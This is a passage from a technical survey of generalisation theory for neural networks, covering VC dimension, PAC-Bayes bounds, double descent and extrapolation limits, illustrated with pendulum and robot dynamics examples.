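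The formula that requires fewer examples applies only if the class contains a perfect function, and noise-free labels, such as those from a frictionless pendulum, don't guarantee one. Ben-David and colleagues studied labels that follow a fixed rule from outside the class. In that case, the number of examples needed depends on the largest number of inputs on which two functions in the class can disagree. If this maximum is finite, the algorithm can memorise labels, and the number of examples needed again grows roughly like 1/ε. If it is infinite, as it is for half-planes, the number of examples needed still grows at least like 1/ε², and some classes need the full k/ε².

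### The VC dimension of a network

The best general result for ReLU networks comes from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. They proved that the largest VC dimension possible with W weights and L layers is between

c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W,

where c and C are constants.

The upper bound comes from holding m inputs fixed and varying the network's W weights. The weight space divides into regions, and within each region the output at each of the m inputs is a polynomial in the weights. Polynomials in W variables can produce only a limited number of patterns of positive and negative signs, which limits the number of ways the network can label the inputs.

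The lower bound comes from a network built to work as a lookup table. It stores the labels as binary digits in its weights, much as the sine class stores them in w. The first layer selects one of the stored numbers, and the later layers extract the requested digit. More layers can extract more digits, so depth raises the VC dimension.

With a million weights and ten layers, WL·log₂W is about 200 million, up to constants. With the paper's explicit constants, the VC dimension is at most about 120 million if the ten layers have equal numbers of weights. The lookup-table construction reaches about 11 million with the same number of weights and layers, but that network has some 900,000 inputs, so a network with a few dozen inputs may well have a smaller VC dimension. On a computer that stores each weight in 32 bits, a million weights have 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. Shattering k points takes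 at least 2ᵏ different functions, so the VC dimension can't exceed 32 million.

The VC dimension also depends on the activation function. For step functions, which jump from one constant value to another, it is of order W log W however many layers there are. For sigmoid networks, theorists know only that it can be as large as order W² and is at most of order W⁴, according to *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022).

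A robot data set of 100,000 transitions takes about half an hour to record at 50 transitions a second. The rough estimate of 200 million for the VC dimension is 2,000 times as large. Even with a VC dimension of 120 million, the bound would stay vacuous until the robot had recorded about 650 million transitions, and a gap of 0.1 would require some 200 billion, or roughly 130 years of recording. The bound also assumes independent examples, which successive steps of a trajectory are not. Even 100,000 independent examples bring the first term down to 0.1 only if the VC dimension is about 59 or less. A single neuron with 58 inputs has a VC dimension of 59.

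Networks much too large for the bound to guarantee low error often still predict well on new in-distribution inputs. Such a bound can be valid but, as Zhao puts it, "numerically loose" for models that fit their training data exactly.

### Outputs that are numbers

A dynamics model predicts numbers, such as the angular velocity a moment later, so yes-or-no labels don't describe its task. The pseudodimension extends VC dimension to such models by giving each input its own threshold. It is the largest m for which we can choose inputs x₁, …, xₘ and thresholds y₁, …, yₘ so that, for every way of assigning "above" or "below" to the inputs, some function in the class lies on the assigned side of every threshold. For a pendulum, we would choose m states and a threshold velocity for each, then ask whether changing the network's weights can produce every combination of predictions above and below those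 thresholds.

The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues also apply to the pseudodimension, so the figures above don't shrink when a network outputs numbers instead of labels. Theorems similar to the VC bound then limit the generalisation gap for losses that have a maximum value.

The pseudodimension ignores how far a prediction is from its threshold. The fat-shattering dimension requires every prediction to be at least a margin γ above or below its threshold, so it is never larger than the pseudodimension and can be much smaller. For example, if a function's slope is at most s, it can't be γ above a threshold at one point and γ below the same threshold at another unless the points are at least 2γ/s apart.

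### How VC dimension limits representation

The last section showed that bumps hidden between the sample points limit what any algorithm can learn from the samples. A separate argument using bumps, which involves no data, shows how many weights a network needs.

We can divide the d-dimensional unit cube into small cubes with sides of length 0.2, five along each direction and 5ᵈ in total. At the centre of each small cube, we place a bump that rises to +0.1 or dips to −0.1 and returns to zero at the cube's walls. The resulting functions are gentle, with a slope of 1, because each bump changes by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. We can choose the sign of each bump freely, so there are 2^(5ᵈ) such functions.

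Suppose one architecture can approximate every one of these functions with an error below 0.1 at every point. Its output must then be positive where the target is +0.1 and negative where the target is −0.1. The targets include every pattern of signs on the grid, so the network class shatters the grid and its VC dimension is at least 5ᵈ. The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues then implies that WL·log W is at least of order 5ᵈ.

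The table gives the grid size and the number of weights that the explicit constants imply for ten layers with equal numbers of weights.

| Inputs d | Example | Grid points 5ᵈ | Weights needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Arm with two joints: angles, velocities, motor commands | 15,625 | about 200 |
| 12 | Position, orientation and velocities of a drone | 244 million | about 2 million |
| 21 | Arm with seven joints | 477 trillion | over 2 trillion |

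An accuracy of 0.1 is a loose requirement, because the bumps are only 0.1 high and a network that always outputs zero just misses it. The two-joint arm is easy, but the seven-joint arm would need a network with two trillion weights, and nobody is going to train one that large to control an arm.

A class flexible enough to approximate every slope-1 function of 12 inputs this well has a VC dimension of at least 244 million, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires at least about 244 million/ε examples. Choosing a different architecture doesn't lower this requirement, because it comes from the functions the class has to approximate.

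*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) introduced this argument, with smoother bumps and a grid whose spacing shrinks with the error. If the targets have n bounded derivatives, bumps on a grid of spacing 1/N can be no higher than about N^(−n). To achieve an error below roughly that height, the class must shatter Nᵈ points, so its VC dimension must be at least of order ε^(−d/n). Yarotsky combined this with the older bound that the VC dimension is at most of order W², and concluded that at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights are necessary. If the number of layers grows only like a power of log(1/ε), about ε^(−d/n) weights are necessary, apart from logarithmic factors. He also constructed networks of about that size that achieve error ε. With 12 inputs and two bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about 64 times as many weights at limited depth, and at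 least 8 times as many at any depth.

Very deep, narrow networks can achieve the rate that needs fewer weights, as Petersen and Zech note. But an earlier theorem, cited in Yarotsky's paper, shows that about ε^(−d/n) weights are necessary at any depth if the weights vary continuously with the target. The rate with fewer weights is therefore possible only if a tiny change in the target can make the weights jump, so it is doubtful that ordinary training would find such networks.

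The argument depends on the activation function only in its estimate of the VC dimension, so it is easy to adapt to other activation functions. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) repeats it for networks whose activation function is a power of ReLU.

Average error needs a different proof because a network could flatten some of the bumps, losing the right sign at those grid points, and still have a small average error. Achour and colleagues quote a 2020 survey by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, *Neural Network Approximation*, which concluded that VC theory could not handle this case. Two years later, Achour and colleagues found a way to apply VC theory to it. Two bump functions with randomly chosen signs differ at about half the grid points, so they are far apart even on average. An enormous number of such functions are all far from one another, and a class that approximates them all must contain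 as many well-separated functions. A theorem by Mendelson bounds that number using the fat-shattering dimension. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) also derived sharp lower bounds for average error from VC dimension.

For smooth functions and ReLU networks, achieving a given average error takes the same network size as achieving that error in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, accuracy on average takes far fewer samples than accuracy at every point. The equivalence in network size doesn't hold for every class of functions. Achour and colleagues show that networks of step functions can approximate on average any function that increases in each of two or more inputs, but that networks of any size have a worst-case error of at least ½ on some of these functions.

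All these lower bounds apply to architectures that must be able to represent every function in a large class. A network that represents only one law of motion may need very few weights, just as ten neurons are enough to represent the sine function.

### A large VC dimension does not predict failure

VC theory implies that a network will underfit when its VC dimension is too low, though there is an exception. The theory doesn't show that a network will overfit when its VC dimension is too high, although people often assume this.

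Suppose we want to predict from a pendulum's angle and angular velocity whether it will go over the top. The answer is yes for fast motion in either direction and no for the slow states in between. A half-plane can't cover both fast groups without also covering slow states between them, so it makes mistakes however much data it has. This is called underfitting, and a richer class can fix it. A small class can also avoid underfitting if someone has chosen it well, like the engineer's, which contains the exact law.

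A large VC dimension raises an upper limit on the generalisation gap, but not necessarily the gap itself. A limit above 100% is compatible with any gap, including none. The lower bound of √(k/(320m)) concerns the worst distribution for the class, and the distribution in a given application may be much easier. Petersen and Zech make the same point about the textbook curve in which total error first falls and then rises as a network grows. The curve adds an approximation error that shrinks with W to an estimation term that grows roughly like √(W/m). Both terms are upper limits, so the rising part doesn't prove that larger networks learn badly.

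Having more weights than training examples is therefore not enough to explain why a dynamics model fails, because VC theory does not determine whether such a model will do well or badly, even on in-distribution inputs.

### The bound covers only the training distribution

The VC bound holds for every distribution of inputs, provided the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. It does not apply if the network is later given inputs from a different distribution.

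A pendulum shows how much difference this makes, even for intervals, a class with a VC dimension of 2. Suppose we want to predict from the pendulum's angle whether gravity's pull on it, which follows the sine of the angle, is stronger than at 7°. Between 0° and 180°, the answer is yes only between 7° and 173°, so one interval classifies every angle correctly. If we train on 100,000 independent examples with angles between 0° and 10°, the VC bound puts the expected error within 2.6 percentage points of the training error, with 95% confidence.

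The interval from 7° to 10° fits the examples perfectly, as do the correct interval, from 7° to 173°, and every interval in between. They all have an expected error of zero under the training distribution, and the bound holds equally for each. But on angles spread evenly from 0° to 180°, the shortest interval is wrong on 91%. More examples from the same range would tighten the bound but wouldn't help to choose between the intervals.

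The problem is milder for regions that are rare in the training data but not absent. If a region has probability p under the training distribution and the expected error is ε, the error rate inside the region can be as high as ε/p. For example, if one transition in a thousand comes from large swings, a network with an expected error of 1% can still be wrong on all of those transitions. To guarantee at most 10% errors on them, ε has to be 0.0001, which requires on the order of 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension, even when the class contains a perfect function. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, and no number is enough when p is zero.

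## Experiments that tested capacity theory, and the tighter bounds that followed

VC theory can't determine whether a network with more weights than examples will predict well. A 2016 experiment illustrated this by showing that the same networks could predict well or no better than chance, depending only on the labels in their training data. Researchers have since derived bounds that depend on which function training finds, and some come close to measured error rates.

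### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image networks twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories. They used the true labels the first time and gave every training photograph a random label the second time, keeping the photographs, architectures and training settings the same. Training took only a little longer with random labels, and the networks memorised almost all of them. The team had expected training to fail or slow down substantially, because random labels contain nothing to learn about new photographs.

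| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after random labels | Test accuracy after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

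When trained on random labels, the Inception network made no errors on the training photographs and got about 90% of the test photographs wrong, the same as guessing. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm and the number of examples is the same for random and true labels. If it is valid, it must allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error for the true labels too, where the measured gap was 14 points.

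Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure of capacity, has the same problem. It measures how closely the best function in the class matches random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs, on average. A class that can match any labels has the highest possible value, 1, so the resulting bound is vacuous.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out the possibility that training can reach only a small, simple part of the class. If it could reach only simple functions, the gap between training error and error on new photographs would be small whatever the labels. Random labels force a high error on new photographs, so the training error would also have been high, but it was almost zero.

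The table also shows that capacity doesn't explain why some networks do better than others. Inception and the three-layer plain network have similar numbers of weights and both memorise random labels, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points when they are trained on the true labels. Explicit measures against overfitting matter less than the choice of network. Adding randomly cropped copies of the photographs and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%.

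A network needs surprisingly few weights to memorise its training data. Hornik and colleagues had shown that m neurons can match any values at m inputs, and Zhang and colleagues gave a construction with 2m + d weights for inputs of d numbers each. All m neurons share the same d input weights, chosen so that each training input has a different weighted sum, and the inputs are ordered by these sums. The biases are set so that the first input activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can then set the m output weights one at a time, each to correct the output at the next input. About 103,000 weights are enough to memorise the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each.

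### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again. The textbook curve includes only the first fall and the rise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues described the full pattern, called double descent, in 2019. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example.

For linear regression, the shape can be calculated exactly. Suppose we fit 100 noisy measurements using p independent, normally distributed features. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, we choose the smallest, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero. The measurement noise then adds an expected error of p/(99 − p) times the noise variance when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times the noise variance when p is above 101.

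| Features p | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the measurements, and reproducing the noise exactly can require very large weights. With 1,000 features, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all the features. Noise can therefore cause less error in a model with ten times as many weights as examples than in one with half as many weights as examples. The total error also includes the part of the true signal that the model misses, which depends on the task.

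### Margins, norms and the limits of uniform convergence

The VC bound relies on uniform convergence, which means that it limits the largest gap of any function in the class. One way to tighten such a bound is to shrink the class to functions like those that training finds. Margin and norm bounds do this. A network's margin on an example is the amount by which the score of the correct category exceeds the next highest score, and a norm measures the size of the weights or how far they have moved from their starting values. Roughly, the expected error is at most

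(share of training examples with margin below γ) + (size of the weights)/(γ√m),

where m is the number of examples. Small weights keep the scores from changing quickly between inputs, so a network with small weights and large margins can't produce as many different labellings.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of digits, m, and stopped each run once 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). But the weights moved further from their starting values as m increased, so the bounds grew in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as many examples cut the test error by more than half but made the bounds almost five times as large. The training updated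 the weights after each example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

They then proved that shrinking the class further doesn't always help. In one of their examples, each input has a short part that determines the label and a very long part that is pure noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent picks up the signal in its weights, along with a trace of the noise in every training example. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to these traces, so the classifier is nearly always right.

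Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a data set that was just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the reversed noise points directly against the traces in the weights, so the classifier's error on this data set is 100%, although its expected error is close to zero. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this gap, so it is at least 1 − ε even if the class contains only functions that gradient descent finds and that all have an expected error below some small ε.

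This is consistent with the result that the number of examples needed on the worst distribution depends on VC dimension. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning on every distribution and still fail to explain how well a particular algorithm performs on a particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights.

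Norm bounds have since improved for shallow networks. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) multiplies the distance each neuron's incoming weights moved during training by the size of its outgoing weights, and derives a bound from the sum of these products. Neurons whose incoming weights barely moved contribute little, so the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons. In the paper's experiments, the bound was below 100% for networks with far more weights than examples, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

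### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes bounds allow some functions a larger gap than others. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the prior, which gives more probability to some settings than to others. After training, we choose a second distribution, called the posterior, usually centred on the trained weights. The bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

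average expected error ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the posterior of ln(posterior probability/prior probability). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as the posterior concentrates on settings that have low probability under the prior. We may choose the posterior after looking at the data, but we must fix the prior beforehand.

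Compression bounds use the same idea. If a code chosen in advance can compress a trained network to b bits, a prior that gives each b-bit description probability 2^(−b) makes KL equal to b·ln 2. With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and b = 10,000, the penalty is 24 percentage points. For a million weights stored at 32 bits each, it is about 1,360 points.

Unlike a capacity bound, this one can be tighter for true labels than for random ones. A network that memorised the photographs' labels can reproduce them from the photographs, so describing the network must take at least as many bits as describing the labels. Random labels from ten categories take about 3.3 bits each, so the penalty is at least √(ln(10)/2), or 107%, for any number of examples. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, which would make the bound useful.

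For large networks, a simple choice of prior and posterior still gives a vacuous bound. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) calculated one for a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.8% on MNIST. The prior was a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for every weight. The posterior had a standard deviation of 0.048, the largest value that kept the loss of accuracy within 3%. The KL divergence between them was about 2.5 per weight, or more than 10 million in total, and the resulting bound was 946.8%.

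The same paper presents a new bound of 8.8% for this network, but it is not a valid guarantee. Vashishtha uses a prior over data distributions instead of weights. The proof requires an upper limit on the divergence between prior and posterior, but the formula gives a lower limit, based on how many training images fall into each of 256 cells. The penalty added to the training error was 8.7 points for all six networks in the paper, and its calculation ignores the labels. In the random-label experiment, a network that had memorised its training labels would therefore get a bound of 8.7%, although it would be wrong on 90% of new images.

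### Bounds close to the measured error

Other researchers have obtained valid error bounds well below 100%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) adjusted the posterior to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible, and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used compression. Their bounds apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network, whereas Bazinet and colleagues (2026) bounded the error of the original network by comparing it with a simpler substitute. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these results next to its own.

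| Data | Source | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues | about 1% | 11.6% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |

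Göring and colleagues split the training set into five parts and, for each part, train a network on the other four. The final network uses all the data. They then measure three rates:

- how often a nearest-neighbour rule gives the wrong label to a held-out image, by copying the labels of the training images with the most similar features in the network's last hidden layer;
- how often the network disagrees with this rule;
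- how often it disagrees with the final network on new images.

The final network can be wrong only where at least one of these happens, so its error is at most the sum of the three rates, plus an allowance for chance.

The method resembles ordinary testing but gives a weaker guarantee. If nobody used the test images to choose the network, an error of 4.3% on 10,000 of them implies, with 95% confidence, an expected error of at most about 5.5%. The three rates are more useful for finding where errors come from. When the team varied the width of a network on CIFAR-10, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule fell steadily, and only the disagreement between the rule and the network peaked at the interpolation threshold. In another experiment, they added a training penalty that pushed images of the same category apart in the hidden layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy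 fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether anything mysterious remains. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already explain double descent and why networks generalise even though they could memorise noise. He points out that other models behave the same way. For example, a very high-degree polynomial with a mild penalty on its higher-order terms can fit pure noise and still learn a simple pattern when there is one. Wilson attributes this to a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple functions that doesn't exclude complicated ones.

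But a bound calculated after training doesn't explain why gradient descent found a function with a short description or well-grouped features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Simon, Kunin and colleagues, sets out a programme called "learning mechanics", which studies the dynamics of training. Göring and colleagues suggest that this programme might answer the question, which they leave open. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an explanation has to include. Wilson makes a good case that the random-label experiment is compatible with existing theory, but the theory doesn't yet predict before training which architecture will do well on which data.

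### Data from trajectories

All these bounds assume independent examples, but a dynamics model learns from successive steps of a trajectory, which are not independent. One solution is to count each whole trajectory as a single example. Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this for networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next. A thousand recordings of a thousand steps each then count as a thousand examples instead of a million.

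Their bound also depends on sequence length through the factor (uᵗ − 1)/(u − 1), where t is the number of steps and u limits how much the network can amplify its internal state at each step. This factor never exceeds 10 when u is 0.9, but it reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps when u is 1.1.

A single long recording can be enough to bound the generalisation gap if the effect of the system's starting state fades over time. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds* (Petreczky, Leth and colleagues, 2026) assumes that when a system receives the same inputs from two different starting states, the difference between the two trajectories after t steps is at most a constant times τᵗ, for some τ below 1. It assumes the same of the learned model. Steps far apart in the recording are then almost independent, and the generalisation gap after N steps is at most of order ln N/√N. As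 a rough guide, if the effect of a system's state takes 100 steps to fade, 100,000 recorded steps are equivalent to about 1,000 independent examples.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) proves a similar PAC-Bayes bound for stable linear systems and allows noise with no fixed upper limit. A frictionless pendulum satisfies neither set of assumptions. If we release it at 5°, it keeps swinging to 5°, so a longer recording only repeats the same motion.

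### New inputs from the same distribution

For trajectories, "expected error" in these theorems means the long-run average error while the system keeps running under the same conditions. Engineers often need more than a bound on this error, because they use the model to choose new actions, which change the states the system visits. According to Petreczky, Leth and colleagues, this is why system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements, concentrates on recovering the true system's parameters. For some linear and nearly linear systems, they prove that the error in the recovered system shrinks roughly like N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of data, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. The proof requires inputs varied enough to distinguish the candidate systems.

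A bound for image networks likewise covers only the distribution its data came from. Göring and colleagues calculated a bound from labelled photographs in ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet categories. They present this as an extension to changed distributions, but the bound applies only to further photographs from the same source as ImageNet-V2. For one set of pretrained features, the nearest-neighbour rule had an error bound of 23.1% on the original ImageNet, but its measured error on ImageNet-V2 was 37.5%. Part of the increase may be due to the smaller number of labelled photographs available for comparison.

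If a network is trained only on pendulum swings of 5° to 10°, neither the VC bound nor the generalisation bounds in this section limit its error at 170°.

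## What can be proved about inputs the training data never covered

No proof can limit the error at 170° using only data from swings of 5° to 10°. It is a theorem that no method can do better than guess without an assumption that links small swings to large ones. Given such an assumption, other theorems establish how far from the data the predictions remain reliable.

### Two laws that fit the same data

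Suppose an engineer measures how strongly gravity pulls a pendulum back at angles between 5° and 10°, and considers two laws for the pull. It could be proportional to the sine of the angle or, like the pull of a spring, to the angle itself. With the same constant, the two laws differ by at most about 0.5% in this range, but at 170° the spring law gives 17 times the true pull.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a limit on how well anyone can choose between two such candidates. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them under the training distribution, and suppose that n independent measurements have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Then any method of choosing, such as comparing errors on held-out data, has a probability of at most

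Φ(√n·ε/(2σ))

of being right when the truth is whichever candidate it handles worse. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the pendulum, in units of the pull at 90°, ε is about 0.00047. If σ is 0.01, the limit is 59% with 100 measurements and 99% with 10,000, so enough data from the same range can settle the matter.

More data can't help if the candidates agree exactly throughout the range. A second pendulum could be identical except for a rubber stop that it hits at 90°. Small swings of the two pendulums would produce the same recordings, so ε would be zero and the limit would be 50% for any number of measurements. This is the identification problem, in which functions agree on every training input but differ elsewhere, so the data alone can't determine which is correct.

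Training still returns one function, but which one depends on the inductive bias. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) describes ten networks that started from different random weights and learned from the same noise-free data. They agreed in the training region and tended to disagree outside it. The paper also points out that a unique answer can still be wrong, as when the one straight line that best fits points from a parabola misses the curve almost everywhere.

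### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The no-free-lunch theorem covers every possible function instead of two. Wolpert set it out in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), and Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds predicts whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible outcomes. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one outcome, about only one kind in two outcomes, and about neither in the remaining outcome.

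If all four are equally likely, every algorithm is right half the time on the untasted kinds, even one that picks whichever method did worst in cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. It amounts to assuming that the tasted bowls carry no information about the others, so the theorem describes a world in which learning is impossible. Without that assumption, a weaker statement still holds: for every algorithm that uses only data, there is some problem on which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. Every such algorithm therefore needs an inductive bias. This is compatible with VC theory, whose guarantees are relative to a chosen hypothesis class.

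Real problems are also very unlike most possible ones. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ possible labellings of a data set can be compressed by at least 100 bits. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of most of the real data sets they tried by much more than that. They also found that networks are biased towards simple functions, even on kinds of data they were not designed for. For example, networks designed for photographs learned from tables of figures rearranged as images.

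This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't solve the identification problem, because the sine law and the spring law are both simple. Aguilar and colleagues note that an assumption such as smoothness is enough to escape the theorem, but that their own limit needs only two smooth candidates to apply.

### Rare regions and importance weighting

Many regions are rare in the training data rather than absent. Suppose a region holds a share p of the training inputs and a share q of the inputs in use, and a network's error rate is e₁ inside the region and e₀ elsewhere. Then

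measured error = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₀,

error in use = q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₀.

If p is 0.1% and q is 10%, total failure in the region contributes 0.1 percentage points to the measured error and 10 points to the error in use. If the error rate elsewhere is 1%, the overall error rate is 1.1% in testing and 10.9% in use.

Importance weighting corrects for the difference by counting some training examples more heavily than others. *Progression* (2024) traces the method to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use, an example at x gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The expected weighted loss on training inputs is then

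Σ P(x)·[Q(x)/P(x)]·L(x) = Σ Q(x)·L(x),

which is the expected loss in use. In the example, the weight is 100 inside the region and about 0.9 outside.

Large weights make the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average of w², which is 10.8 here, so 100,000 training examples give about the same precision as 9,250 from the distribution in use. If the region held only one training input in a million, the weight would be 100,000 and the same data would give the precision of about ten examples. There would also be a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 came from the region, in which case the weighted average would leave the region out.

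When p is zero, the weight requires a division by zero. *Progression* notes that work on the method often assumes the weights have an upper limit. This assumption rules out regions with no training data. Weighting also has a weakness when a large network fits every example exactly. The loss is then zero under any set of weights, so the weights don't distinguish one perfectly fitting function from another.

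### A bound for a changed distribution

Even where weighting is impossible, we can bound the error in use by comparing the two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for yes-or-no labels. For every function h in the hypothesis class,

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

The error under P is the in-distribution error. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of the errors under P and Q that any single function in the class achieves. It is large if no function in the class has low error under both distributions, for instance because the correct labels have changed.

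The divergence d measures how much P and Q differ for this class of functions. For any two functions in the class, the share of inputs on which they disagree can differ between P and Q. The largest such difference, over all pairs of functions, is ½·d. The divergence is large if two functions agree on nearly all training inputs but disagree on many inputs in use, so it measures how severe the identification problem is.

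To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. Under Q, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most ½·d larger under Q than under P. The two functions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so under P the share is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

In the last example on VC dimension, the training angles lie between 0° and 10°, and the angles in use are spread evenly from 0° to 180°. λ is zero in this example because the correct interval makes no errors, and the short interval, from 7° to 10°, has no training error. But an interval that covers everything above 10° and one that covers no angles agree on all the training inputs and disagree on 94% of the inputs in use. The bound on the short interval's error is therefore 94%, close to its true error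 of 91%. The bound is also 94% for the correct interval, whose true error is zero.

Capacity enters the bound in several ways. Replacing the unknown error under P with the training error adds the usual VC term, which shrinks as examples accumulate. Estimating d requires m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and adds

4·√((2k·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m),

where k is the VC dimension and 1 − δ the confidence. For k = 120 million, the upper limit for the ten-layer network with a million weights, this drops below 1 only at about 100 billion inputs.

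A richer class also has more pairs of functions that might disagree, so d can only grow, while λ can only shrink. A general-purpose network can represent a pendulum's law, so λ is close to zero as long as the law stays the same. But the network can also represent many other functions that fit the same recordings, and more recordings of the same kind don't reduce d. To lower the bound, we have to collect data elsewhere or assume enough about the target to exclude some of these functions.

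### Linear targets

If a target is a linear function of n inputs plus a constant, n + 1 exact measurements determine it everywhere, provided the measured inputs don't all lie in a flat set of dimension less than n. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applies this idea to predicting a controller's actions. The controller minimises a cost that is quadratic in the states and actions of a linear system. It plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. An observer who sees some states and actions, but not the cost, wants to predict the action in a new state.

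The first action always has the form Mx + b, where x is the state and M and b depend on the cost. Two different costs can fit the same observations. The difference between their predictions then has the same form, and it is zero at every observed state. It must therefore be zero on the whole line through any two observed states, and on the whole plane through any three that aren't in a line. The set built up in this way is the affine hull, and every cost that fits the observations predicts the right action throughout it. Unlike the convex hull, the affine hull has no edge, so the prediction can be exact arbitrarily far from the data.

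For an input outside the affine hull, the error is at most the input's distance from the hull times the remaining uncertainty about M. Another observation inside the hull adds no information.

These results require exact observations, no limits on the actions, and an observer who knows the linear dynamics and how far ahead the controller plans. Jin and colleagues also used eight simulated observations of a controller that planned ten steps ahead to predict what it would do when planning only two. Replanning with the inferred cost, which uses the knowledge that the actions came from a plan, gave a mean error of 0.38, compared with 1.86 for a linear rule fitted directly to the actions in the same data. Adding 5% noise to the observed actions barely changed either figure.

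*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that ReLU networks can also learn linear targets beyond their data if their training inputs are diverse enough. It shows that these networks quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin, so they get most nonlinear targets wrong. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that the output of tanh and sigmoid networks with one input levels off to a constant instead.

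### Additive targets and unseen combinations

Additivity is a weaker assumption than linearity. An additive function has the form f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where each part can be any function of its own variable. Suppose there are two switches and we have data for every setting except both on. For an additive function,

f(on, on) = f(on, off) + f(off, on) − f(off, off),

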